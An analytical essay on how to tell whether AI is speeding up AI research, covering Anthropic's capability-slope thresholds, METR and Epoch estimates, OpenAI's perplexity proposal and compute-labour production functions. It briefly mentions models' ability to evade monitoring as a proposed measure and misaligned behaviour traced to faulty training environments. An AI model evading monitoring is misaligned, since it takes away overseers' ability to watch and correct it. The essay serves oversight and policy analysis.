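To test for acceleration, Anthropic plots the scores of its frontier models, the most capable ones at the time, against their dates. It chooses one model as the break point, fits one straight line to the scores before that model and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 corresponds to the doubling in Anthropic's policy if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the speedup.

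Anthropic published the results for two break points in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

| Break point | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by one model, or less than three months, changed the estimated speedup from slightly under twofold to more than fourfold. The earlier slope barely changed because it is based on a longer run of models. The later slope covers only about four and a half months in the first row and two months in the second, and both times it depends heavily on Mythos Preview's score. Over two months, a one-point error in that score changes the slope by about six points a year. Anthropic's uncertainty intervals for individual models extend about four points or more to either side.

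Choosing the break date after seeing the data adds a bias toward finding an acceleration. Mythos Preview's high score is the reason to look for a break just before it. Anyone who tries several dates and keeps the steepest result will sometimes find an acceleration where there is none. Statistical tests for a break at an unknown date therefore require a larger change for significance. A company can avoid this bias by naming the break date in advance.

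The baseline can also change. In the card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days after the one for Mythos Preview, Anthropic lowered its estimate of the slope through Opus 4.6 from 15.7 points a year to 13.6. Anthropic refits the whole index as it adds models and test results, which probably explains much of the difference. It considers such shifts well within its error bars, but they are large enough to matter here because a rise of 29 points a year is more than double 13.6 but less than double 15.7. A threshold should therefore require both slopes to come from the same version of the index.

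Opus 4.7 was roughly on the revised trend line, at 1.0 point above it, and Opus 4.8 was also on trend. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were both above the line fitted to the models before Mythos Preview, and Opus 5 was the first Opus model above it. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic did not interpret this as a change in slope beyond the one already visible with Mythos Preview, though it called the picture inconclusive. For both Mythos 5 and Opus 5, it concluded that there had been no sustained doubling attributable to AI.

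Anthropic also left Opus 5 out of the slope ratio because it did not consider the model part of the frontier, even though the model's score of 162.1 was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured. The decision is defensible because Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 was far smaller than the margin of error. But letting the company decide which models count gives it some control over the result.

### How long a doubling takes to show

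A worked example shows how much data the test needs. Suppose a laboratory's score normally rises by 15 points a year, and individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. (Anthropic's interval for Mythos 5, taken at face value, implies a measurement error of about that size.) The laboratory produces six evenly spaced models and fits a line through them. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

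standard error = scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the dates from their average)

If the six models are evenly spaced over half a year, their dates are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 years. The squared distances from the average date add up to 0.175, so the standard error is 2 ÷ √0.175, or about 4.8 points a year. If the same six models span three months instead, every distance halves and the standard error doubles to about 9.6.

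The table shows the range a typical result would give for the slope if the true pace has doubled to 30 points a year. This assumes that the baseline and the scatter are known.

| Period covered by six models | Standard error | 95 per cent interval around 30 | Chance of detecting the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4.8 | 21 to 39 | about 88 per cent |
| Three months | 9.6 | 11 to 49 | about 35 per cent |

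After six months, the old pace of 15 is clearly outside the interval. After three months, it is still inside, and the laboratory would miss the doubling about two times in three. If the pace had stayed at 15, the interval after three months would extend to about 34, so the laboratory could not rule out a doubling.

More frequent releases reduce the standard error less than waiting does. Twelve models in three months would bring it down only to about 7.4, and the reduction would be smaller if several of them were versions of one underlying model, because their errors would be related. But at double the pace, a year's worth of progress would happen during a six-month wait. The fivefold pace in OpenAI's framework would be much easier to detect, because on this scale it would be 75 points a year, more than six standard errors above the baseline after three months.

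Even the six-month result shows only that the pace of progress has increased, not that it has doubled, because the lower end of the interval, 21 points a year, is 1.4 times the baseline. A policy that sets its threshold at double the baseline therefore has to specify whether the best estimate must reach that level or the whole interval must lie above it. Under the stricter rule, a typical six-month result would not meet the threshold until the true pace reached about 39 points a year, or 2.6 times the baseline. A cautious company could instead treat the threshold as met unless the whole interval lies below double the baseline.

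In this example, Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above trend, almost three times the scatter, so ordinary noise does not explain the gap well. But one model's result is not enough to tell a jump from a steeper slope. After a jump, progress continues at the old pace from a higher level, so a year later the laboratory is still about six points ahead of where it would have been. If the slope doubles instead, the laboratory is fifteen points ahead after a year, and its lead keeps growing.

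By November more models were available, some of them unreleased, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used them to estimate how much the company's pace had changed since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the result as 1.9 times the slope from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a range that Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also reports. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

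These results are good evidence that progress has sped up, but weak evidence about whether the speedup is above or below a factor of 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took them to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope, which is a different hypothesis. If dprkay's fit is right, the rate of progress has not doubled. The public data can't settle whether it has, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

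### Ahead of one trend and on another

In the spring, Mythos Preview seemed to represent about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, while outside estimates placed it on the existing trend on Epoch's index. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. This difference in tests can make the indices disagree, since a laboratory may improve its models much faster at coding than at mathematics.

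A reader replied to Todd, though, that both readings used the same data. Epoch had not published a score for Mythos Preview, and the chart that put it on trend had converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale. A different mix of tests therefore cannot be the main explanation. The more important difference is that Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, while the chart compared it with the best models from any company. Both readings can be correct, because Anthropic had been behind on the index, and a company that catches up will be ahead of its own trend but in line with the industry's.

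The conversion also added some error. Todd heard that Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, which made all of Anthropic's scores slightly too high. This constant error distorts comparisons with other companies' models but does not change the slope of Anthropic's own scores.

METR's assessment shows the same disagreement, since its estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than others are. A company that is only catching up can therefore meet a threshold that compares it with its own past. Such a threshold may be acceptable for detecting self-improvement inside one laboratory, but it is a poor guide to how soon new dangers will appear in the world.

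### The break of 2024

AI progress sped up in 2024, before AI agents were much help to researchers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April, when growth in the best score on its index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, an increase of about 90 per cent. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. METR's time horizons also began to grow 40 per cent faster in October of that year.

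Epoch AI tested this more carefully in April 2026. Comparing two slopes can mislead, because a more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simple line, even when the rate of progress hasn't changed. Epoch AI therefore compared how well eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the scores up to some date, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. It also ran versions that filled in the days between releases, so that a faster release schedule would not look like faster progress.

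Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch's index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best predictions on these three measures. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

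The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and laboratories have not concentrated on this setting in training. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in overall capability may therefore have sped up less than the headline figures suggest.

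A threshold that compares the present with the past gives different results depending on whether its baseline is from before or after this break. Suppose the best score on Epoch's index now rose by 24 points a year.

| Baseline | Slope (points a year) | Ratio | Doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Equal periods before and after | 11.5 | 2.1 | Yes |
| After April 2024 | 15 | 1.6 | No |

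Anthropic's February 2026 wording compared progress with the 2018–2024 rate, so nearly all of its baseline came before the break. The present wording also requires double the fastest rate sustained over an extended period without significant help from AI, which suggests a baseline from after the break. On Epoch's figures, this change raises the threshold from about 16 points a year to about 30. OpenAI's baseline is progress in 2024, and the break falls in the middle of that year.

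The later baseline is better for detecting self-improvement, because reasoning models showed how fast progress could go before AI did much of the research. But the break may not have happened at every company at once. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024, responded to METR's assessment by separating the index by company. On this reading, only OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, and the change looked industry-wide because they then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, so each company's slope had doubled only once.

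If the argument is right, Anthropic's fastest extended rate before late 2025 would be the slow one. Measured against only its own history, the company could then meet the threshold through a change that OpenAI went through a year earlier. Including other companies' models in the baseline would guard against that, but it would miss a real acceleration in a laboratory that started from behind. nostalgebraist concedes that the data are sparse and noisy, and the similar size of the two breaks does not prove that they had the same cause.

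### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that needs no benchmarks. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly harness the result. He concludes that developers should compare models by their perplexity on unseen text. A model that gives every correct next token (a word or a fragment of one) a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A better model assigns higher probabilities to the correct tokens and has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, also called the pretraining loss because pretraining is the stage that reduces it.

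Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone. Because such a limit applies to the level a model has reached rather than the speed of progress, it can be applied with one measurement of one model, which avoids much of the statistical difficulty of estimating slopes.

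OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of data from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. On this measure, the speed-up would meet a threshold of double or even five times the earlier pace.

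The ratio is so large partly because the earlier line is nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same perplexity, though they are nearly three years apart. In those years OpenAI's models learned to reason and Epoch's index rose faster than ever, but perplexity alone would have shown almost no progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied the accumulated improvements all at once, so the steep line may show OpenAI catching up. If so, the stalled period is a misleading baseline.

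Since February the disagreement has reversed. OpenAI's perplexity has broken from its trend, but capability indices have not broken from theirs. METR offered a hypothesis to explain this on 5 December, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. Under this hypothesis, models differ in how much they gain from producing many tokens of output, so a model can become much better at prediction without an equal gain in what it achieves by reasoning at length.

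The measurement is also in doubt. Models that divide text into longer tokens have a harder prediction to make for each token, and OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and notes that OpenAI used little test data.

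Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details.

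Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses everything models learn in reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index, a gap of about a year's progress at 15 points a year. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. METR had rejected perplexity in its forecasting study for much the same reason.

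The second objection is that laboratories could cheat with almost no downside, by changing the training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

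The first objection can be quantified, at least for models whose weights are public. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, correcting for differences in how they divide text. It then predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 per cent (95 per cent interval 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The results were similar for different kinds of text, which weakens another criticism of OpenAI's figures, that measuring on code favours recent models because they train on more of it.

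If the result carries over to the leading laboratories, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, and under a real cap the remaining progress might well be faster, because laboratories would move their effort to whatever the cap didn't restrict. Ivanov also uses an extreme example to show that perplexity can be a poor measure of capability. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other.

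Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. According to 凤凰网, the others are a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Adding capability after training would cover o3 as well as GPT-4.5, but it would also bring back the benchmarks that Pachocki's proposal was meant to avoid.

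## Separating AI's contribution from compute and staffing

A laboratory can show that its models are improving twice as fast as before without showing that AI is the cause, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds depend on the cause. The laboratory can observe only its total progress, and all the inputs to that progress change at once. Developers have increased the training compute of the largest models about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Researchers also keep changing their methods. To isolate AI's contribution cleanly, the laboratory would have to be compared with an otherwise identical one that didn't use AI, which doesn't exist.

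### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists who want to know how much of a factory's output comes from its workers and how much from its machines use a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A very simple one for AI research is

pace = √(labour × compute)

In this model, the pace of research is the square root of labour times compute, so the two have equal weight. Labour means all the research work, whether people or AI systems do it, and compute means what the laboratory has for experiments. Both start at 1. If labour doubles and compute stays the same, the pace rises to √2, or about 1.41. Doubling the pace requires four times as much labour if compute stays the same, or twice as much of both.

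| What happened | Labour | Compute | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents add three times the staff's own output | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| The laboratory doubles its staff and its chips, without help from AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The same staff get four times the chips | 1 | 4 | 2 |

All three laboratories would have the same line on a capability chart, but only in the first has AI sped anything up.

The formula doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once (one of Tadepalli's examples), and the next improvement of the same size usually takes more work. Laboratories have therefore needed more staff and more chips every year just to keep a steady pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes, for a rough calibration, that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both tripled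 each year. So if a laboratory usually doubles its staff each year, another doubling should not raise its pace, and "twice the labour" has to mean twice what the usual growth would have supplied.

Equal weights are only a convenient starting point. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of the research budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is one third, doubling labour multiplies the pace of research by only 1.26, and doubling the pace takes eight times the labour.

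The formula also covers only the pace at which methods improve. Laboratories get the rest of their progress from larger training runs. If larger runs normally supply half of all progress and keep growing as usual, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, as the arithmetic of effective compute showed. With equal weights in the formula, that takes nine times the labour. An even split between methods and compute is probably close to the true one. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better methods account for 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons and compute for the rest.

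Compute and staffing are also hard to separate because a laboratory can now use compute to add labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) defines total labour as the human staff plus the number of AI researchers that the laboratory's chips can run. An hour of chip time spent on an agent therefore counts as both compute used and labour produced. This overlap is becoming more important. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

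Suppose a laboratory buys 50 per cent more chips and uses all the new ones to run agents, which together do as much work as its staff. Labour doubles, compute for experiments stays the same, and the pace of research rises by 41 per cent. Only part of this gain is due to AI, because without capable agents the laboratory would have used the new chips for experiments and gained 22 per cent (√1.5). Compared with that alternative, AI raised the pace by about 15 per cent. Anyone estimating AI's contribution therefore has to specify what the laboratory would otherwise have done with the chips.

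### When AI speeds up only part of the work

The formula treats labour as one substance, but AI speeds up some research tasks much more than others. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If AI makes 80 per cent of the work ten times faster, the whole takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the old time, an overall speed-up of about 3.6 times. Making that 80 per cent a hundred times faster would raise the overall speed-up only to 4.8, and no improvement on those tasks could raise it above 5. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 90 per cent of the work would raise it to 5.3. Once AI is fast at the tasks it can do, an assessor learns more from the list of tasks it cannot yet do than from how fast it does the others.

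This version assumes that the slow tasks stay the same size, but researchers can reorganise their work. If analysis takes almost no time, for example, they can study each experiment more closely and run fewer of them. Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when one input cannot replace another and rises as substitution becomes easier. Tadepalli derives a ceiling on research output when AI can do a given share of the tasks with unlimited compute. If AI can do 80 per cent of the tasks and the elasticity is 0, the ceiling is five times the output of the staff alone, the same as in the simple formula. At Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of 0.61, which comes from a model of AI automation in the whole economy, the ceiling is about 62 times that output. Nobody has a good measurement of this elasticity for AI research.

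Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that even with full automation, progress could be limited by how well a laboratory can divide work between millions of virtual researchers, coordinate them and combine their results.

### Can labour replace compute?

The most disputed elasticity is the one between labour and compute. The square-root formula corresponds to an elasticity of 1. The general version, again with equal weights, is

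pace = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity

If the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough researchers could make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, so extra labour helps less and less, and the pace can't rise above a ceiling however many researchers the laboratory adds. The table shows the ceiling for several values of the elasticity, and how much labour it would take to improve methods at two and five times the old pace with no extra compute.

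| Elasticity | Highest possible pace | Labour needed for double the pace | Labour needed for five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| 0.67 | 4 | 5.8 times | Out of reach |
| 0.71 | 5.7 | 5.2 times | About 1,700 times |
| 0.83 | 32 | 4.5 times | About 54 times |
| 1 | No limit | 4 times | 25 times |

The elasticity hardly matters for a doubling of the pace unless it is close to 0.5, but it determines whether AI labour could produce a fivefold pace at all. The dispute therefore matters much more for a fivefold threshold like OpenAI's than for a doubling threshold like Anthropic's.

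Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so if companies responded by shifting strongly towards compute, the two must be easy to substitute. On this reasoning, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. Their second version replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, because the largest models have grown so quickly. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a value below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra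 researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither number deserves much weight. The sample has only 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu warn that assuming a constant ratio could make the second version's estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

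Researchers at Epoch AI have used evidence from other industries to argue that compute will be a bottleneck. In American manufacturing, the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research is similar, they wrote, a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency improved tenfold. There is also evidence from AI research itself. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a review of past advances by a University of Chicago team, found that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale.

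Tom Davidson answered the manufacturing argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists usually estimate these elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, so applying them to a laboratory with thousands of times its present labour is a huge extrapolation. They also observe what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. An elasticity of 0.7 would mean that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up AI software only about sixfold, which Davidson finds implausible. Such researchers could stop bad experiments early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of the process, options with no real equivalent in a factory.

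Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because the largest models also need more and more compute. Davidson points out that the world can run far fewer such experiments than ten years ago, since the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed down. This seems a good objection to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate taken literally, because hiring could not have made up for the loss if large experiments and labour were perfect complements. It is a weaker objection to a moderate bottleneck, because laboratories were adding staff throughout, which could have hidden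 some of the bottleneck's effect.

Davidson's guess corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would not prevent a fivefold pace, but AI would have to do the work of dozens of laboratories. The evidence remains mixed, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), and much depends on whether useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, which is still unclear.

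### Taking compute out of the measure

An assessor can avoid part of this dispute by measuring algorithmic efficiency instead of overall progress, because in principle efficiency doesn't rise just because a laboratory buys more chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, describes two ways to estimate efficiency from data. An assessor can track how the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls, or how much capability a fixed amount of compute produces over time.

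Both methods need each model's release date, capability and training compute. Laboratories now rarely publish training compute, and few models have exactly the same capability, so a handful of points can determine the trend. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold monthly improvement continued for a year, the total improvement would be 5 to the power of 12, or about 244 million-fold.

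More careful estimates still differ widely. Tadepalli pooled four of them in October 2026. The most relevant, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), uses the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test to infer how much more efficient models have become to run, after allowing for cheaper hardware. At the low end, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained old kinds of model with and without individual innovations. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly later developers match an existing model with less compute.

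| Source | What it measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Innovations that help equally at every scale | 1.1 times |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates pooled | 2.5 times (range 1.5 to 7.5) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Compute needed to run a model at a fixed score | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later stages (Ho's best guess) | 10 times (2 to 50) |
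| MIRI | Catching up with an existing model | 16 to 60 times, depending on the averaging |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that even similar numbers can mislead. Three well-known estimates all imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months, but two concern training and the third concerns running finished models. A laboratory that trains a small model on the outputs of a large one also appears very efficient if the estimate leaves out the compute that went into the large one. Ho calls the evidence as a whole "pretty shoddy", though he still thinks a severalfold improvement each year is likely.

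A more basic problem is that removing compute from the measure doesn't fully remove its influence. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important innovations save more compute at larger scales. Replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with a modern transformer reduced the compute needed 6.3-fold in small experiments and 26-fold in experiments thirty times larger. Measured logarithmically, that change accounts for 72 per cent of the efficiency gains they found at 2023 levels of compute. The result rests on small experiments, extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude to the largest models. If it holds, a laboratory that builds a much bigger data centre will become more efficient even if its researchers discover nothing that year.

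Measuring efficiency doesn't separate AI's contribution from people's, because researchers calculate efficiency as a residual, the progress that compute doesn't explain. That residual includes the work of new hires, purchases of better data and ideas copied from competitors, along with anything AI contributed.

The rate of efficiency gains also matters for another condition in Anthropic's threshold, that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Tadepalli asks whether AI could keep speeding up research with a fixed number of chips and staff. In Tadepalli's model, this feedback loop sustains itself if each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI at least twice as efficient. The estimated factor is about 2.1, barely above that minimum, and the loop sustains itself in 49 per cent of simulations. Uncertainty about efficiency affects this result more than all the other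 inputs combined, and the model omits experimental compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on Epoch's index raises research output by at least 15 per cent. They put the recent figure at no more than 9 per cent, though rising.

### Could an acceleration hide in the error?

According to the May 2026 critique that proposed replacing OpenAI's lagging indicator with a time horizon, a fivefold acceleration might already be within the measurement error. The argument relies on a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency improves 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The fastest halving rate in the interval is about 3.2 times the slowest (14.3 ÷ 4.5).

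The interval is so wide that a doubling of the pace could easily go undetected. A fivefold rise would be easier to detect because it would cut the halving time from 8.4 months to 1.7, far outside the interval. Even from the slowest rate, a halving time of 14.3 months, it would cut the halving time to 2.9 months.

A fair test compares an estimate for the baseline period with one for the recent period. If each had an independent error of the published size, their ratio would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. A true doubling would then typically give a range from 0.9 to 4.5, which includes 1 (no change), while a true fivefold rise would give a range from 2.2 to 11.

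But the estimates for the two periods share some errors. If analysts overestimate the halving time by the same proportion in both periods, for instance because they use the same flawed test, the error cancels when they divide one rate by the other. If half the variance were common to both periods, the range around an estimated doubling would narrow to between 1.1 and 3.6, which just excludes a ratio of 1, or no change. Errors that grow over time don't cancel. Laboratories have published less about their compute since 2024, and the 2024 estimate covers only the first stage of training, whereas many recent gains come from later stages.

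The critique is more convincing about the time available. The published interval comes from 231 models released over eleven years, but OpenAI's threshold concerns "several months", in which a laboratory might produce only five or six models, so the error would be much larger. The argument therefore shows that nobody should try to confirm either threshold from a few months of public efficiency data, but it doesn't show that a fivefold acceleration could continue for long without being measurable.

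### How Anthropic traced the gains behind Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic had to find the cause of a real change of pace, when Claude Mythos Preview came out above the company's earlier trend. According to the system card, it interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify rather than estimating a production function from its accounts. They confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time, and Anthropic concluded that human research was responsible. It called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive research. It gave external reviewers more detail.

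Interviews suit this purpose better than any of the statistics above, since they concern particular discoveries at one laboratory, but researchers may overrate their own part in a success. An interview about a breakthrough can also establish who had the idea but will probably miss many small contributions, such as code that took a day instead of a week. Those contributions matter because the threshold depends on how much sooner the advance arrived because of AI. A researcher could honestly credit a human with the idea even if AI's help brought the advance months earlier.

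Anthropic gave three further reasons. The first was that earlier models had helped to build Mythos Preview, so even if AI had caused a speed-up, it would have come from those models and not the one being assessed. This is a reasonable point about a single model, but it matters little for the present pace route, which concerns the company's rate of progress regardless of which model caused it.

The second reason implicitly used a production function. Technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because promising ideas still need compute to be tested at scale. Doubling progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Anthropic did not publish the weights it used, but the conclusion holds for any of the weights discussed here. With equal weights, four times the labour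 doubles the pace of methods and raises overall progress by half, if compute supplies the other half of progress at its usual rate. With a weight of one third for labour, overall progress rises by only about 30 per cent, and doubling it would take 27 times the labour, not far from Anthropic's figure. The staff's estimate may well be too high, which would strengthen the conclusion.

Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real but turned out to be smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it checked only claims in the model's favour. Such a check can find contributions that were overstated but not ones that were overlooked.

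Together, these reasons make it fairly unlikely that AI had doubled Anthropic's pace by April. But human ideas may not explain the whole jump. Todd considered an unusually large training run one of the more plausible explanations. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that the model was about five times as large. In that case, much of the gain came from compute. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not published the figures.

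### The data an assessor would need

The most useful missing figures are how much compute laboratories use for final training runs, experiments, agents doing research, and serving customers. Cunningham and colleagues found estimates for experiments at a few companies but almost nothing on what laboratories spend to run AI agents for research. An assessor needs these figures for several years, because moving chips from experiments to agents can change the pace of research while total compute stays the same.

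Headcount has to be broken down by role. Whitfill and Wu had only total staff numbers, so they assumed that the ratio of researchers to other staff stayed constant. Under that assumption, a company that hired a large sales force would appear to have gained research labour. Cunningham and colleagues would also separate researchers from engineers and senior staff from junior. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest also recording how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than people.

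An assessor who knows the quantity and cost of each input can estimate how fast total research effort is growing by weighting each input's growth by its share of the budget. Suppose staff account for 40 per cent of spending and double in a year, experiments account for 50 per cent and triple, and agents account for 10 per cent and grow tenfold. Total effort then grows about 2.9 times (2^0.4 × 3^0.5 × 10^0.1). Despite their tenfold increase, agents contribute only 22 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The calculation understates AI's contribution if the agents also became more capable during the year, and it is unreliable when budget shares change very quickly, as OpenAI's recently did.

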